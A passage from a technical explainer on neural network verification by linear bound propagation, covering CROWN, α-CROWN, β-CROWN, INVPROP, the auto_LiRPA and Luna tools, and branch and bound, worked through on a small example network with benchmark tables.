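| ℓ1: the absolute changes add up to at most ε | Largest absolute coefficient | The input with the largest coefficient takes the whole change |

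Concretization adds no error of its own, so all the looseness comes from the relaxations. It is also the only step that depends on the shape of the input region, for both the intermediate bounds and the final one. A verifier can therefore handle a new kind of region, such as the set of sentences an attacker can produce by replacing a few words with synonyms, if it can minimise a linear function over that region.

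### The example network, worked backward

The example network outputs f = −2 ReLU(b₁) + ReLU(b₂), which has a true minimum of −33. The interval bounds on the inputs of the four ReLUs are [−5, 7] for a₁, [−10, 18] for a₂, [−36, 28] for b₁ and [0, 32] for b₂. The table shows the lower bound on f as it is propagated back to the input, once with a lower slope of 0 for every unstable ReLU and once with CROWN's rule.

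| After this step | Lower slopes of 0 | CROWN's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the second hidden layer | −0.875b₁ + b₂ − 31.5 | the same |
| Substitute b₁ and b₂ | −1.5r₁ + 2.75r₂ − 31.5 | the same |
| Relax the first hidden layer | −0.875a₁ − 35.875 | −0.875a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 35.875 |
| Substitute a₁ and a₂ | −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875 | −10x₁ + 10.125x₂ − 35.875 |
| Concretize | −42 | −66 |

In the first step, ReLU(b₁) has the coefficient −2, so it is replaced by its upper line, the chord 0.4375b₁ + 15.75. The ReLU of b₂ is stable and equals b₂. In the third step, r₁ has a negative coefficient and is replaced by the chord (7/12)(a₁ + 5), while r₂ has a positive coefficient and is replaced by its lower line. The two columns differ only in this lower line.

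In the slope-0 column, the linear function equals −36.75 at the centre (0, 1), and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2.625. With ε = 2, its minimum is −36.75 − 2 × 2.625 = −42. Over an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, its minimum would be −40.66. Recomputing the bounds for the ball could give a tighter result, because the smaller region would narrow the interval for a₂ to [−6, 14] and tighten its relaxation.

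The bound of −42 proves the specification "f > −50", which the interval bound of −56 is too loose to prove. The improvement of 14 comes from the second step, where r₁ receives −3.5 through b₁ and 2 through b₂, and the two partly cancel.

The upper bound improves from 32 to 24.29, compared with a true maximum of 18.86 for f. ReLU(b₁) uses its lower line, which is 0 under both slope rules, so f ≤ b₂ = 2r₁ + r₂. Both coefficients are positive, so r₁ and r₂ use their chords, which gives f ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26. This bound is largest at (2, 3), where the chord for a₁ is exact but the chord for a₂ gives 10.29 and the ReLU gives 6.

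### Why CROWN's rule does worse than intervals here

CROWN's rule assigns the ReLU of a₂ a lower slope of 1, because 18 is larger than 10. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but the line falls to −10 at the left end of the interval, where the ReLU's output is 0. Since r₂ has a coefficient of 2.75, this lowers the bound by up to 27.5.

The bound loses the full 27.5 because the linear function is smallest at (2, −1), where a₂ is exactly −10. The slope-0 bound is −38.5 at that point, and subtracting 27.5 gives −66. Interval bounds avoid this loss because they use the constant 0 as the lower bound on r₂.

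CROWN's rule is much more accurate elsewhere in the region. At (−2, 3), where f is 18, its linear bound gives 14.5 and the slope-0 bound gives −35. Concretization uses only the minimum of the linear bound over the region, so accuracy at other points does not improve the final bound.

The error can also compound. If the verifier also uses CROWN's rule to compute the intermediate bounds backward, the interval for b₁ grows from [−36, 28] to [−40, 38.67], and that for b₂ changes from [0, 32] to [−8, 24.29]. The bound on the output then falls to −78. A verifier can limit this error by keeping the tighter of the interval bound and the linear bound for each neuron, since both are sound. LeCates and Wu report that their test suite checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds on every test instance. As the example network shows, CROWN's slope rule guarantees this only if the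 tool takes the tighter of the two bounds.

### Forward mode and the hybrids

Forward mode starts at the input and gives each node a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the input. At a weighted sum, the new lower bound uses a predecessor's lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if the weight is negative. At a nonlinear operation, the verifier concretizes the linear bounds on the operation's input into a numerical interval, uses that interval to construct the relaxation, and substitutes the linear bounds into it. A single pass therefore produces all the intermediate and final bounds.

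On the example network, forward mode with lower slopes of 0 gives [−56, 24.29]. The upper bound is as good as backward mode's, but the lower bound is no better than the one from intervals. Forward mode bounds b₁ and b₂ separately before it reaches the output. The upper bound on b₁ is 4.67x₁ + 2.33x₂ + 11.67. The lower bound on b₂ is only 0, because forward mode replaced r₁ and r₂ with zero when computing it. This discards the information that a large r₁ raises b₂, so the two contributions of r₁ to the output can no longer cancel. Backward mode adds these contributions before relaxing r₁.

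Xu and colleagues also describe two hybrids, which use a method that takes less computation for the intermediate bounds and a backward pass for the output. IBP+Backward takes the intermediate bounds from intervals, as in the table above, and generalises CROWN-IBP, an earlier method for training feed-forward networks. Forward+Backward takes the intermediate bounds from forward mode. With slopes of 0, the two hybrids give the same result on the example network, because forward mode improves only the upper bound on b₂, from 32 to 24.29, and the ReLU of b₂ is stable in either case.

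### What each mode costs

Let r be the time for one ordinary evaluation of the network, D_x the number of inputs that can vary, D_y the number of outputs to bound, and N the number of neurons that need bounds. Xu and colleagues give these costs, where O(·) means "proportional to, at most":

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Intervals | O(r) |
| One backward pass, with intermediate bounds already available | O(D_y r) |
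| IBP+Backward | O(D_y r) |
| Forward mode | O(D_x r) |
| Forward+Backward, when D_y is much smaller than D_x | O(D_x r) |
| Backward mode for all neurons | O(N r) |

Intervals need two numbers per neuron. A backward pass needs one coefficient per neuron for each output, and forward mode needs one per neuron for each varying input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and nine margins, so forward mode handles over 300 times as many coefficients per neuron as a backward pass from the margins.

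The last row of the table shows how much computation the original CROWN method requires. It treats every hidden neuron as an output in turn, and an image network can easily have tens of thousands of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that this approach cannot scale to large graphs or be used for efficient training. During training, loss fusion reduces D_y to 1, so IBP+Backward requires the same amount of computation as interval bound propagation, up to a constant factor.

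For networks with few inputs, however, forward mode is more efficient than backward mode. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so computing all its intermediate bounds takes about 5r in forward mode and up to 300r in backward mode. Xu and colleagues also suggest forward mode for generative models, which can have far more outputs than inputs.

A verifier can avoid some of the N backward passes. Stable ReLUs need no relaxation, so Luna computes interval bounds first and starts backward passes only for the neurons that those bounds leave unstable. It also skips layers for which LeCates and Wu consider the interval bounds exact, including those where all earlier operations are linear. Interval bounds are exact for the first weighted sum over a box but may not be for two weighted sums in a row, as the earlier example with y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ shows. Skipping the backward pass in that case is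 still sound but can give looser bounds.

### What auto_LiRPA automates

The library auto_LiRPA implements all of these modes for the deep learning framework PyTorch. Its first version appeared in February 2020, according to the project's description as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* page. In the few lines of code shown in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, the user writes the network as an ordinary PyTorch model, wraps it in a BoundedModule object, states which input may vary and by how much, and calls compute_bounds. The library extracts the graph, chooses the rule for each operation, finds the intermediate bounds, and runs the backward pass on a graphics card if one is available. The user can choose between intervals, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN, and can supply a specification matrix to get margins.

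The bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so PyTorch can compute how a small change in the weights would change a bound. This makes it possible to train the network to improve its own bounds.

Li and colleagues list the operations that α,β-CROWN, and through it auto_LiRPA, can bound. They include:

- arithmetic, powers, square roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions
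- ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and GELU
- sums, means, maxima and minima
- matrix products, convolutions and softmax
- operations that only rearrange numbers, such as reshaping or slicing.

For anything else, auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* page lists three pieces of code the user must supply. The first is a PyTorch function that performs the operation, with a "symbolic" method that lets the library recognise the operation in ONNX, a standard file format for networks. The second is a PyTorch module that calls this function. The third is a class of bounding rules, with separate methods for ordinary evaluation, interval propagation, forward mode and backward mode. The user also passes the library a dictionary that links the operation's name to this class.

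Only the third part requires mathematics. For the backward method, the user must find two linear functions that enclose the operation on any interval and write the code that selects between them by sign. The soundness proof assumes these rules are correct, so an error in one can invalidate every certificate that uses it.

The library is still widely used. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the developers of α,β-CROWN state that the tool still gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA. LeCates and Wu note that NeuralSAT, which finished second to α,β-CROWN in the two previous competitions, also relies on auto_LiRPA.

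### Perturbed weights

The algorithm treats the network's input and its weights the same way, since both are nodes without predecessors. A user can therefore fix the input and let the weights vary. In linear layers after the first, the weights and the layer's input may then both be uncertain, so the verifier has to relax their products with McCormick planes. The first layer does not need this relaxation because its input is fixed, which makes its output linear in the weights.

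Xu and colleagues used bounds on perturbed weights to study the flatness of the training loss. Some researchers have proposed that networks generalise better when the loss stays low in a wide region around the final weights. Earlier work had mostly examined flatness by sampling or by measuring curvature at a point. Xu and colleagues instead computed an upper bound on the loss for every set of weights within an ℓ2 distance ε of the current ones, and minimised that bound during training. When the bound is close to zero, every network within that distance provably has a low loss on the training data.

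Xu and colleagues tested this on small networks, with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons, that classified images of handwritten digits or clothing. To make overfitting likely, they used only 10% or 1% of the training data, with batches ranging from 1% of that data to all of it. Networks trained on the flat objective tended to be more accurate on the test set, especially with very large batches. They call this "some evidence" for the hypothesis, but note that side effects of the objective could also explain it. For example, an upper bound on the loss penalises large weights and unstable neurons, which could improve generalisation even if flatness had no effect.

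For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a network like the one in this experiment has about 55,000 weights, so forward mode would need about 55,000 coefficients for every neuron. A backward pass from the loss needs only one coefficient per neuron, because the loss is a single number. The command for this kind of training in auto_LiRPA's *Examples* uses CROWN-IBP by default.

### Graphs that contain derivatives

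Some specifications concern a network's derivatives. Bounding the derivatives over a region gives a Lipschitz constant for that region, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Control engineers can prove that a system returns to its resting state by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases as the system moves. If time is continuous, proving the decrease requires bounds on the function's gradient.

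*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by extending the graph. The method goes through the original graph backward, as automatic differentiation does, and adds nodes that compute the derivatives by the chain rule. The extended graph outputs the Jacobian, the matrix of all first derivatives, which the usual algorithm can bound. The added nodes contain products and need their own intermediate bounds, which the algorithm computes by starting a backward pass at each of these nodes.

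The derivative of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive ones, and undefined at zero. Shi, Wang and colleagues therefore use the Clarke Jacobian, a generalised derivative that at zero may take any value from 0 to 1. For an unstable neuron, the verifier can only bound the derivative between 0 and 1.

For the example network, even intervals give a useful result. Let p, q and s be the derivatives of the ReLUs of a₁, a₂ and b₁, each in [0, 1]. The chain rule gives

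∂f/∂x₁ = 2p(2 − 8s) − 3q(1 + 4s)
∂f/∂x₂ = p(2 − 8s) + 4q(1 + 4s).

Interval arithmetic bounds these derivatives by [−27, 4] and [−6, 22], so f changes by at most 27 + 22 = 49 times the largest change in any input. The true constant is 41, reached where all three unstable ReLUs are active and f = −27x₁ + 14x₂. The estimate is too high because ∂f/∂x₁ is −27 only when p, q and s are all 1, and ∂f/∂x₂ is then 14. The bound of 22 also uses s = 0 in the first term of ∂f/∂x₂ and s = 1 in the second.

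According to Ecosyste.ms, auto_LiRPA gained support for Jacobians in November 2022 and extended that support to more nonlinear operations, including tanh and sigmoid, in December 2025. The extension made it possible to verify Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems that use these activations.

### Other implementations

When auto_LiRPA appeared, other tools had only some of its features. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, ERAN, a verifier written mainly in C++, could bound general networks but was not differentiable, so users could not train on its bounds. DiffAI was differentiable but handled only ReLU networks with feed-forward or residual structure. More recently, jax_verify's *API Reference* lists functions for CROWN and CROWN-IBP that take a function written with JAX, a numerical library, and return bounds on its output.

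Luna is meant for verifiers written in C++, such as Marabou, because calling a Python library from them is awkward and adds start-up time. It consists of about 20,000 lines of C++ and reads networks in the ONNX format. It can compute bounds with intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN, but supports far fewer operations than auto_LiRPA. The only nonlinear activations it lists as supported are ReLU and sigmoid, and it can optimise the slopes only for ReLU.

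LeCates and Wu compared the two tools on the 11 benchmark sets that Luna could handle, out of 16 in the regular track of the 2025 competition. Both tools ran α-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps and a limit of 300 seconds per instance. Without a graphics card, Luna returned bounds within the limit on 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA on 1,887, whether or not the bounds were tight enough to prove the specification. Most of the difference came from image classifiers with 100 classes. On the larger of these networks, auto_LiRPA timed out on all 100 instances and Luna timed out on 30 of them.

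With a graphics card, both tools finished every instance. The table shows the average width of the output bounds and the average time for five of the benchmark sets.

| Benchmark | Luna: width | auto_LiRPA: width | Luna: seconds | auto_LiRPA: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| Images in 100 classes (cifar100) | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 | 25.37 |
| Approximated controllers (linearizenn) | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 | 11.92 |
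| Image classifiers (cora) | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.45 | 21.22 |

Luna's average bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on six of the 11 benchmark sets, equal on four and slightly looser on one, and it ran 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast. Much of the speed advantage on small networks is probably due to start-up time. In the runs without a graphics card, auto_LiRPA took at least 5 seconds on every set, including two on which Luna needed about half a second. Start-up time cannot explain the result on the larger image classifiers, where Luna was more than 90 seconds faster per instance on those that both tools finished. Both tools use the same graph algorithm, so it does not explain the differences in tightness. LeCates and Wu attribute them partly to how Luna optimises the slopes and keeps the intermediate bounds from getting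 looser.

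## Optimising the slopes and the intermediate bounds

On the example network, CROWN's rule for the lower slopes gave a lower bound of −66, and setting those slopes to 0 gave −42, while the true minimum is −33. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which narrows this gap by optimising the slopes.

### Gradient ascent on the slopes

In the example network, only one lower slope affects the lower bound on f, that of r₂ = ReLU(a₂). The other two unstable ReLUs have negative coefficients and use their chords. If α is the slope for r₂ and the intermediate bounds come from intervals, the backward pass gives

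f ≥ −(1.75 + 8.25α)x₁ + (11α − 0.875)x₂ − 35.875.

The coefficient of x₁ is always negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = 2. The coefficient of x₂ changes sign at α = 7/88, or about 0.08. Concretization therefore gives −42 + 16.5α below that slope and −38.5 − 27.5α above it. The best bound is −40.69, at α = 7/88, where the linear function no longer depends on x₂.

A real network has thousands of slopes, and α-CROWN searches for good values by projected gradient ascent:

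1. Choose starting slopes, for example with CROWN's rule.
2. Run the backward pass and concretize the result.
3. Use automatic differentiation to find how the bound changes with each slope.
4. Move each slope in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any value outside [0, 1] to the nearest end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping the best bound found.

Starting from slope 1 with a step size of 0.01, the example network's slope moves to 0.725, 0.45 and 0.175. The next step would take it to −0.1, so the projection resets it to 0. Over these four steps, the bound improves from −66 to −58.4, −50.9, −43.3 and −42. The fifth step overshoots the best slope, 7/88, and reaches 0.165, where the bound is −43.0. Smaller steps would come closer to 7/88, so implementations reduce the step size as they go. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library uses the Adam optimiser by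 default, with an initial learning rate of 0.5 and a decay factor of 0.98.

Every slope in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any step. For the same reason, a proof checker doesn't need to include the optimiser in its trusted code. In TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration*, the proof assistant Lean stores the slopes, and a separate program may tune them before Lean replays the certificate.

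Xu, Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound on each problem. When they later divided the problem into cases, they used 10 steps per case, stopping early if the bound became positive or no longer improved.

### Tightening the intermediate bounds

The slopes also affect the intermediate bounds, if the verifier computes those with backward passes too. In the example network, intervals give b₁ an upper bound of 28, while its true maximum is 22. A backward pass from b₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ replaces r₁ with its chord and r₂ with a lower line of slope α′:

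b₁ ≤ (4.67 + 6α′)x₁ + (2.33 − 8α′)x₂ + 11.67.

With α′ = 0 this is again at most 28. The best slope is 7/24, or about 0.29, which lowers the bound to 24.5. The lower bound on b₁, −36, is already exact. The narrower interval gives ReLU(b₁) a lower chord, and this improves every later step:

| After this step | b₁ in [−36, 28] | b₁ in [−36, 24.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the second hidden layer | −0.875b₁ + b₂ − 31.5 | −0.810b₁ + b₂ − 29.157 |
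| Substitute b₁ and b₂ | −1.5r₁ + 2.75r₂ − 31.5 | −1.240r₁ + 2.620r₂ − 29.157 |
| Relax the first hidden layer, with the best slope for r₂ | −0.875a₁ + 0.219a₂ − 35.875 | −0.723a₁ + 0.181a₂ − 32.773 |
| Substitute a₁ and a₂ | −2.406x₁ − 35.875 | −1.989x₁ − 32.773 |
| Concretize | −40.69 | −36.75 |

The whole calculation is differentiable, including the intermediate bounds. The gradient of the final bound therefore includes the effect of a change in α′ that would lower the limit on b₁, and with it the chord. α-CROWN can therefore optimise the intermediate and final bounds jointly.

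### Separate slopes for each bound

The neuron r₂ now has two lower slopes, 0.29 for the bound on b₁ and 0.07 for the bound on f. Both lines lie below the ReLU, so it is sound to use a different one for each bound. If both bounds had to share a slope, the best choice would be about 0.077. The upper bound on b₁ would then be 27.08 and the final bound −39.69, so most of the improvement would be lost.

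Separate slopes greatly increase the number of parameters to optimise. A network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, all unstable, has 5,000 shared slopes. With separate slopes, each neuron has one for every neuron in the later hidden layers, which makes 10 million in total, or 20 million if lower and upper bounds also have their own. Each bound on the output can add as many as 5,000 more. Stable neurons need no slopes, which reduces these numbers, but on large networks the slopes can still take up a lot of memory.

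### Equivalence with a linear programme

The bound of −36.75 is also the optimum of the linear programme that Wong and Kolter started from. In that programme, the triangle for each unstable r = ReLU(a) requires that r ≥ 0, that r ≥ a, and that r lie on or below the chord.

The minimum is at most −36.75, because the relaxation allows f to reach that value at x = (2, 1.5), where a₁ = 5.5 and a₂ = 0. The triangle for a₁ allows r₁ to lie on the chord, at 6.125, and r₂ can be 0. This gives b₁ = 24.5 and b₂ = 12.25. The chord meets the ReLU at b₁ = 24.5, so f = −2 × 24.5 + 12.25 = −36.75. The minimum is also at least −36.75, because the proof in the table uses only constraints of the linear programme.

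The general argument uses duality. A lower bound on a linear programme can be proved by multiplying its constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up. Suppose the backward pass reaches r with a positive coefficient A. It can multiply r ≥ 0 by μ and r ≥ a by τ, where μ and τ are nonnegative and add up to A. The sum is

Ar ≥ τa,

which is the lower line with slope α = τ/A. Choosing a slope between 0 and 1 is therefore the same as choosing how to divide A between the two constraints. If A is negative, the pass uses the chord. Any valid multipliers give a lower bound (weak duality), and the best ones reach the optimum of the linear programme (strong duality). With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same result as a linear programming solver.

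In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved strong duality for a broad class of relaxations, including those for sigmoid and tanh. They also showed that Fast-Lin and CROWN correspond to particular choices of the multipliers in Wong and Kolter's dual. A backward pass with fixed slopes solves a smaller linear programme, with only two constraints per neuron. Kern and colleagues note that this equivalence requires mild conditions.

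The bound matches the linear programme only with the best possible slopes, and gradient ascent may not find them. The bound multiplies slopes from different layers together, so the search can end at a local optimum. In the example network, even the best slopes leave a gap of 3.75 to the true minimum. At (2, 1.5) the triangle allows r₁ to exceed its true value by 0.625, which lowers f by six times that amount. No choice of slopes can remove this error, because the linear programme has it too.

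### Comparison with linear programming solvers

A linear programming solver needs every triangle before it starts, so its intermediate bounds are fixed. Making them variables would make the problem nonlinear, because the chord's slope, u/(u − l), depends on them. α-CROWN can optimise the intermediate bounds together with the slopes, so it can give a tighter bound than a linear programme built on looser intermediate bounds. On the example network, the linear programme with interval bounds gives a lower bound of −40.69, and joint optimisation gives −36.75.

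A solver can avoid this disadvantage by first solving two linear programmes for each hidden neuron, layer by layer. Joint optimisation can then at best match the solver, as it does in the example network. Salman and colleagues ran such calculations on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues plotted how the bound for one problem changed over 200 optimisation steps. It started much looser than the bound from a linear programme with the same intermediate bounds, but soon became tighter than it. Solving a new linear programme with the optimised intermediate bounds gave a slightly tighter bound still. They reported that the optimisation took one to two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear programme.

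They also measured the effect on complete verification, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each one. The table gives average times in seconds on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. The baseline, BaBSR, computes its bounds with a linear programming solver.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
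| Fixed slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the verifier had no advantage over BaBSR, even though the graphics card processed hundreds of cases at once. The bounds were so loose that the verifier needed too many cases. Optimising the slopes made the verifier 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR without batches, and 4.5 to 44 times as fast with them. BaBSR reached the one-hour time limit on about half of the problems for the Wide and Deep networks, so its true times there would be longer.

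BaBSR ran on a single processor core, so the comparison partly reflects hardware. However, Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that their verifier was still significantly faster than BaBSR when limited to one core and no graphics card. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) report in *Beta-CROWN* that joint optimisation generally gives better bounds than linear programming, even when the linear programming solver accounts for the constraints that define each case.

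Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also use free slopes in *Closing the Loop*, where they put linear bounds around the equations of motion of a system that a neural network controls. As in SLiR, they shift the bounding planes to enclose the equations, which leaves the slopes free for gradient methods to tune.

### Using the output condition

To prove a specification, a verifier only has to rule out inputs that violate it, so it can assume that an input does and look for a contradiction. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to tighten intermediate bounds with a method called INVPROP.

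Suppose every violating input satisfies g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a linear function of the network's outputs. For any γ ≥ 0, the product γg(x) is then zero or negative, so a neuron's value z satisfies

z ≥ z + γg(x).

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole region is therefore a lower bound on z for all violating inputs. The backward pass can compute this bound by starting with coefficient 1 at the neuron and γ times the coefficients of g at the outputs. The verifier optimises γ along with the slopes. Setting γ to 0 recovers α-CROWN.

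For the example network, consider the specification f > −34. It is true, but the bound of −36.75 is too loose to prove it. A violating input would satisfy f + 34 ≤ 0. With slope 0 for r₂, the calculation in the last table for the example network gives f ≥ −0.723a₁ − 32.773, so

a₁ + γ(f + 34) ≥ (1 − 0.723γ)a₁ + 1.227γ.

With γ = 1.38, the term in a₁ vanishes and the right-hand side is 1.70. Every violating input therefore has a₁ ≥ 1.70, up from the previous lower bound of −5. The ReLU of a₁ is now stable and needs no relaxation. Re-optimising the other bounds lowers the upper bound on b₁ to 22 and raises the lower bound on f to −33. No input can satisfy both f ≤ −34 and f ≥ −33, which proves the specification.

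Here a condition on the output tightened a bound in the first layer, which then tightened the later ones. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly, from the last hidden layer back to the input. Kotha and colleagues developed it mainly to enclose preimages, the sets of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. In one test, a network controlled the acceleration of an object moving along a line, and the task was to find all states from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming, took 43 seconds and returned a region 4,021 times as large as the true one. INVPROP took 18 seconds and returned a region 1.46 times as large. For a simulated quadrotor, Kotha and colleagues claim that INVPROP's region is 257 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's, but the volumes they list, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about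 2,570.

The gains in robustness verification were smaller. The table shows how many of 50 images each tool certified on four networks for handwritten digits. DeepSRGR also uses the output condition, but with a linear programming solver.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 31 | 38 | 39 |
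| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 36 | 37 | 40 |

INVPROP added five images in total. DeepSRGR still certified one more image on the third network, but its average times ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours, compared with under 9 seconds for the other two tools.

Kotha and colleagues state that the computation needed to refine every layer with INVPROP grows quadratically with the network's depth, while the computation for ordinary verification grows linearly. The linear estimate seems too low if each hidden layer needs its own backward pass, and Kern and colleagues also give quadratic growth for that case. INVPROP still requires more computation, because each pass has to start at the output and the verifier repeats the passes several times.

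On deep networks, the verifier can limit INVPROP to layers near the output. For an object detector with 167,000 neurons, Kotha and colleagues refined the bounds of only the last two intermediate layers. Of 464 specifications, α,β-CROWN proved 348 without tightening any intermediate bounds. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes each, and INVPROP added another six.

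## Branch and bound and cutting planes

The best slopes give the example network a lower bound of −36.75, and no choice of slopes can close the remaining gap to the true minimum of −33. To go further, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a method known as branch and bound:

1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if the bound proves the specification.
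2. Otherwise, divide the region into two cases that together cover it.
3. Bound each case, and discard it if the bound proves the specification there.
4. Look for a violating input in the remaining cases. If there is one, the specification is false.
5. Divide the remaining cases again, and repeat until none is left.

The lowest bound among all the cases is always a sound bound for the whole region, so the verifier can stop early and still return a useful number.

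### A proof by cases

Splitting a ReLU neuron gives one case in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The table shows how splitting proves that f > −35 in the example network.

| Case | Output in this case | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −2 ReLU(b₁) + b₂ | −36.75 |
| b₁ ≤ 0 | 2r₁ + r₂ | 0 |
| b₁ ≥ 0 | −6r₁ + 5r₂ | −36.75 |
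| b₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≤ 0 | 5r₂ | 0 |
| b₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ 0 | −6a₁ + 5r₂ | −33 |

The first split settles the case b₁ ≤ 0 but does not improve the bound for b₁ ≥ 0. There, the bound still uses the chord for r₁, and the best lower slope for r₂, 0.175, gives f ≥ −9.625x₁ − 17.5, which is −36.75 at x₁ = 2. Splitting on a₁ removes the chord. With a lower slope of 0.3 for r₂, the bound becomes f ≥ −16.5x₁, which is never below −33. The input (2, 1.5) attains this value, so −33 is the exact minimum. The ReLU of a₂ is still unstable, but the verifier doesn't need to split it.

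Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each resulting case and needs no relaxation. Branching therefore makes an incomplete bounding method complete, provided that the bounds take full account of the splits.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

The verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of one input. This narrows the interval of every neuron that depends on that input, so it can tighten many relaxations at once. In the example network, splitting x₁ at 0 and recomputing the intermediate bounds gives f ≥ −34.125 for x₁ ≥ 0 and f ≥ −12.4 for x₁ ≤ 0, so one split is enough to prove f > −35.

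Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs for controllers and neurons for image classifiers. α,β-CROWN can use the linear lower bound it has just computed for a box to choose which input to split next. Li and colleagues prefer this "smart branching" to naive branching, but note that it does not always help.

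### A multiplier for each split

Suppose the verifier splits the example network on a₂ first. In the case a₂ ≤ 0, r₂ is 0, b₁ = 4r₁ is never negative, and f = −6r₁. The chord for r₁ gives f ≥ −3.5a₁ − 17.5, which has a minimum of −42 at (2, 3). This is looser than the bound before the split. The input (2, 3) is also outside the case, since a₂ = 6 there.

CROWN has this weakness because it removes the relaxation of the split neuron but still minimises over the whole box. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects it with a multiplier. For any β ≥ 0, the product βa₂ is zero or negative throughout the case, so

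f ≥ f + βa₂ ≥ −(7 + 3β)x₁ + (4β − 3.5)x₂ − 17.5.

With β = 0.875, the term in x₂ disappears and the bound is −36.75. A multiplier can also tighten the intermediate bounds. Since a₂ ≤ 0, we have a₁ ≤ a₁ − 0.25a₂ = 2.75x₁ ≤ 5.5. With this limit on a₁, the bound on f is −33.

The general rule changes only one step of the backward pass. After relaxing a ReLU layer, the verifier has a coefficient for each neuron's input z. It subtracts β from this coefficient if the case requires z ≥ 0 and adds β if the case requires z ≤ 0. It then continues towards the input as usual, which gives

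f ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c,

where β now lists the multipliers of all the splits, and a, P, q and c depend on the weights, the slopes and the intermediate bounds. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of the right-hand side is

(a + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c.

For fixed slopes and intermediate bounds, the bound is a concave function of β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the CROWN bound. INVPROP's multiplier γ works the same way for a condition on the output.

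With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear programme that includes the split constraints. This equivalence also makes the method complete. Some splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. CROWN cannot detect this and may keep returning a negative bound for an empty case. With multipliers, the bound for such a case can grow without limit, so the verifier can discard the case.

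### Bounding thousands of cases together

All cases use the same network and sequence of matrix operations, and differ only in their intermediate bounds, slopes, multipliers and splits. A graphics card can therefore stack the coefficient matrices of many cases and process them in one backward pass. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel this way.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 specifications for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per specification. BaBSR refers to both the linear programming verifier described earlier and its rule for choosing neurons, and FSB is a more careful rule. The averages include the runs that timed out.

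| Method | Base: cases | Base: seconds | Wide: cases | Wide: seconds | Deep: cases | Deep: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programming | 1,021 | 2,368 | 813 | 2,871 | 401 | 2,751 |
| Optimised slopes, no multipliers | 119,523 | 695 | 80,520 | 496 | 2,455 | 106 |
| β-CROWN with the BaBSR rule | 509,609 | 226 | 217,691 | 118 | 205 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN with the FSB rule | 208,018 | 118 | 116,913 | 78 | 41 | 5.7 |

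On the Base network, β-CROWN with FSB handled about 1,760 cases per second, while the linear programming verifier took more than two seconds per case. β-CROWN with FSB timed out on 3% of the specifications, compared with 36% for linear programming and 17% for optimised slopes without multipliers.

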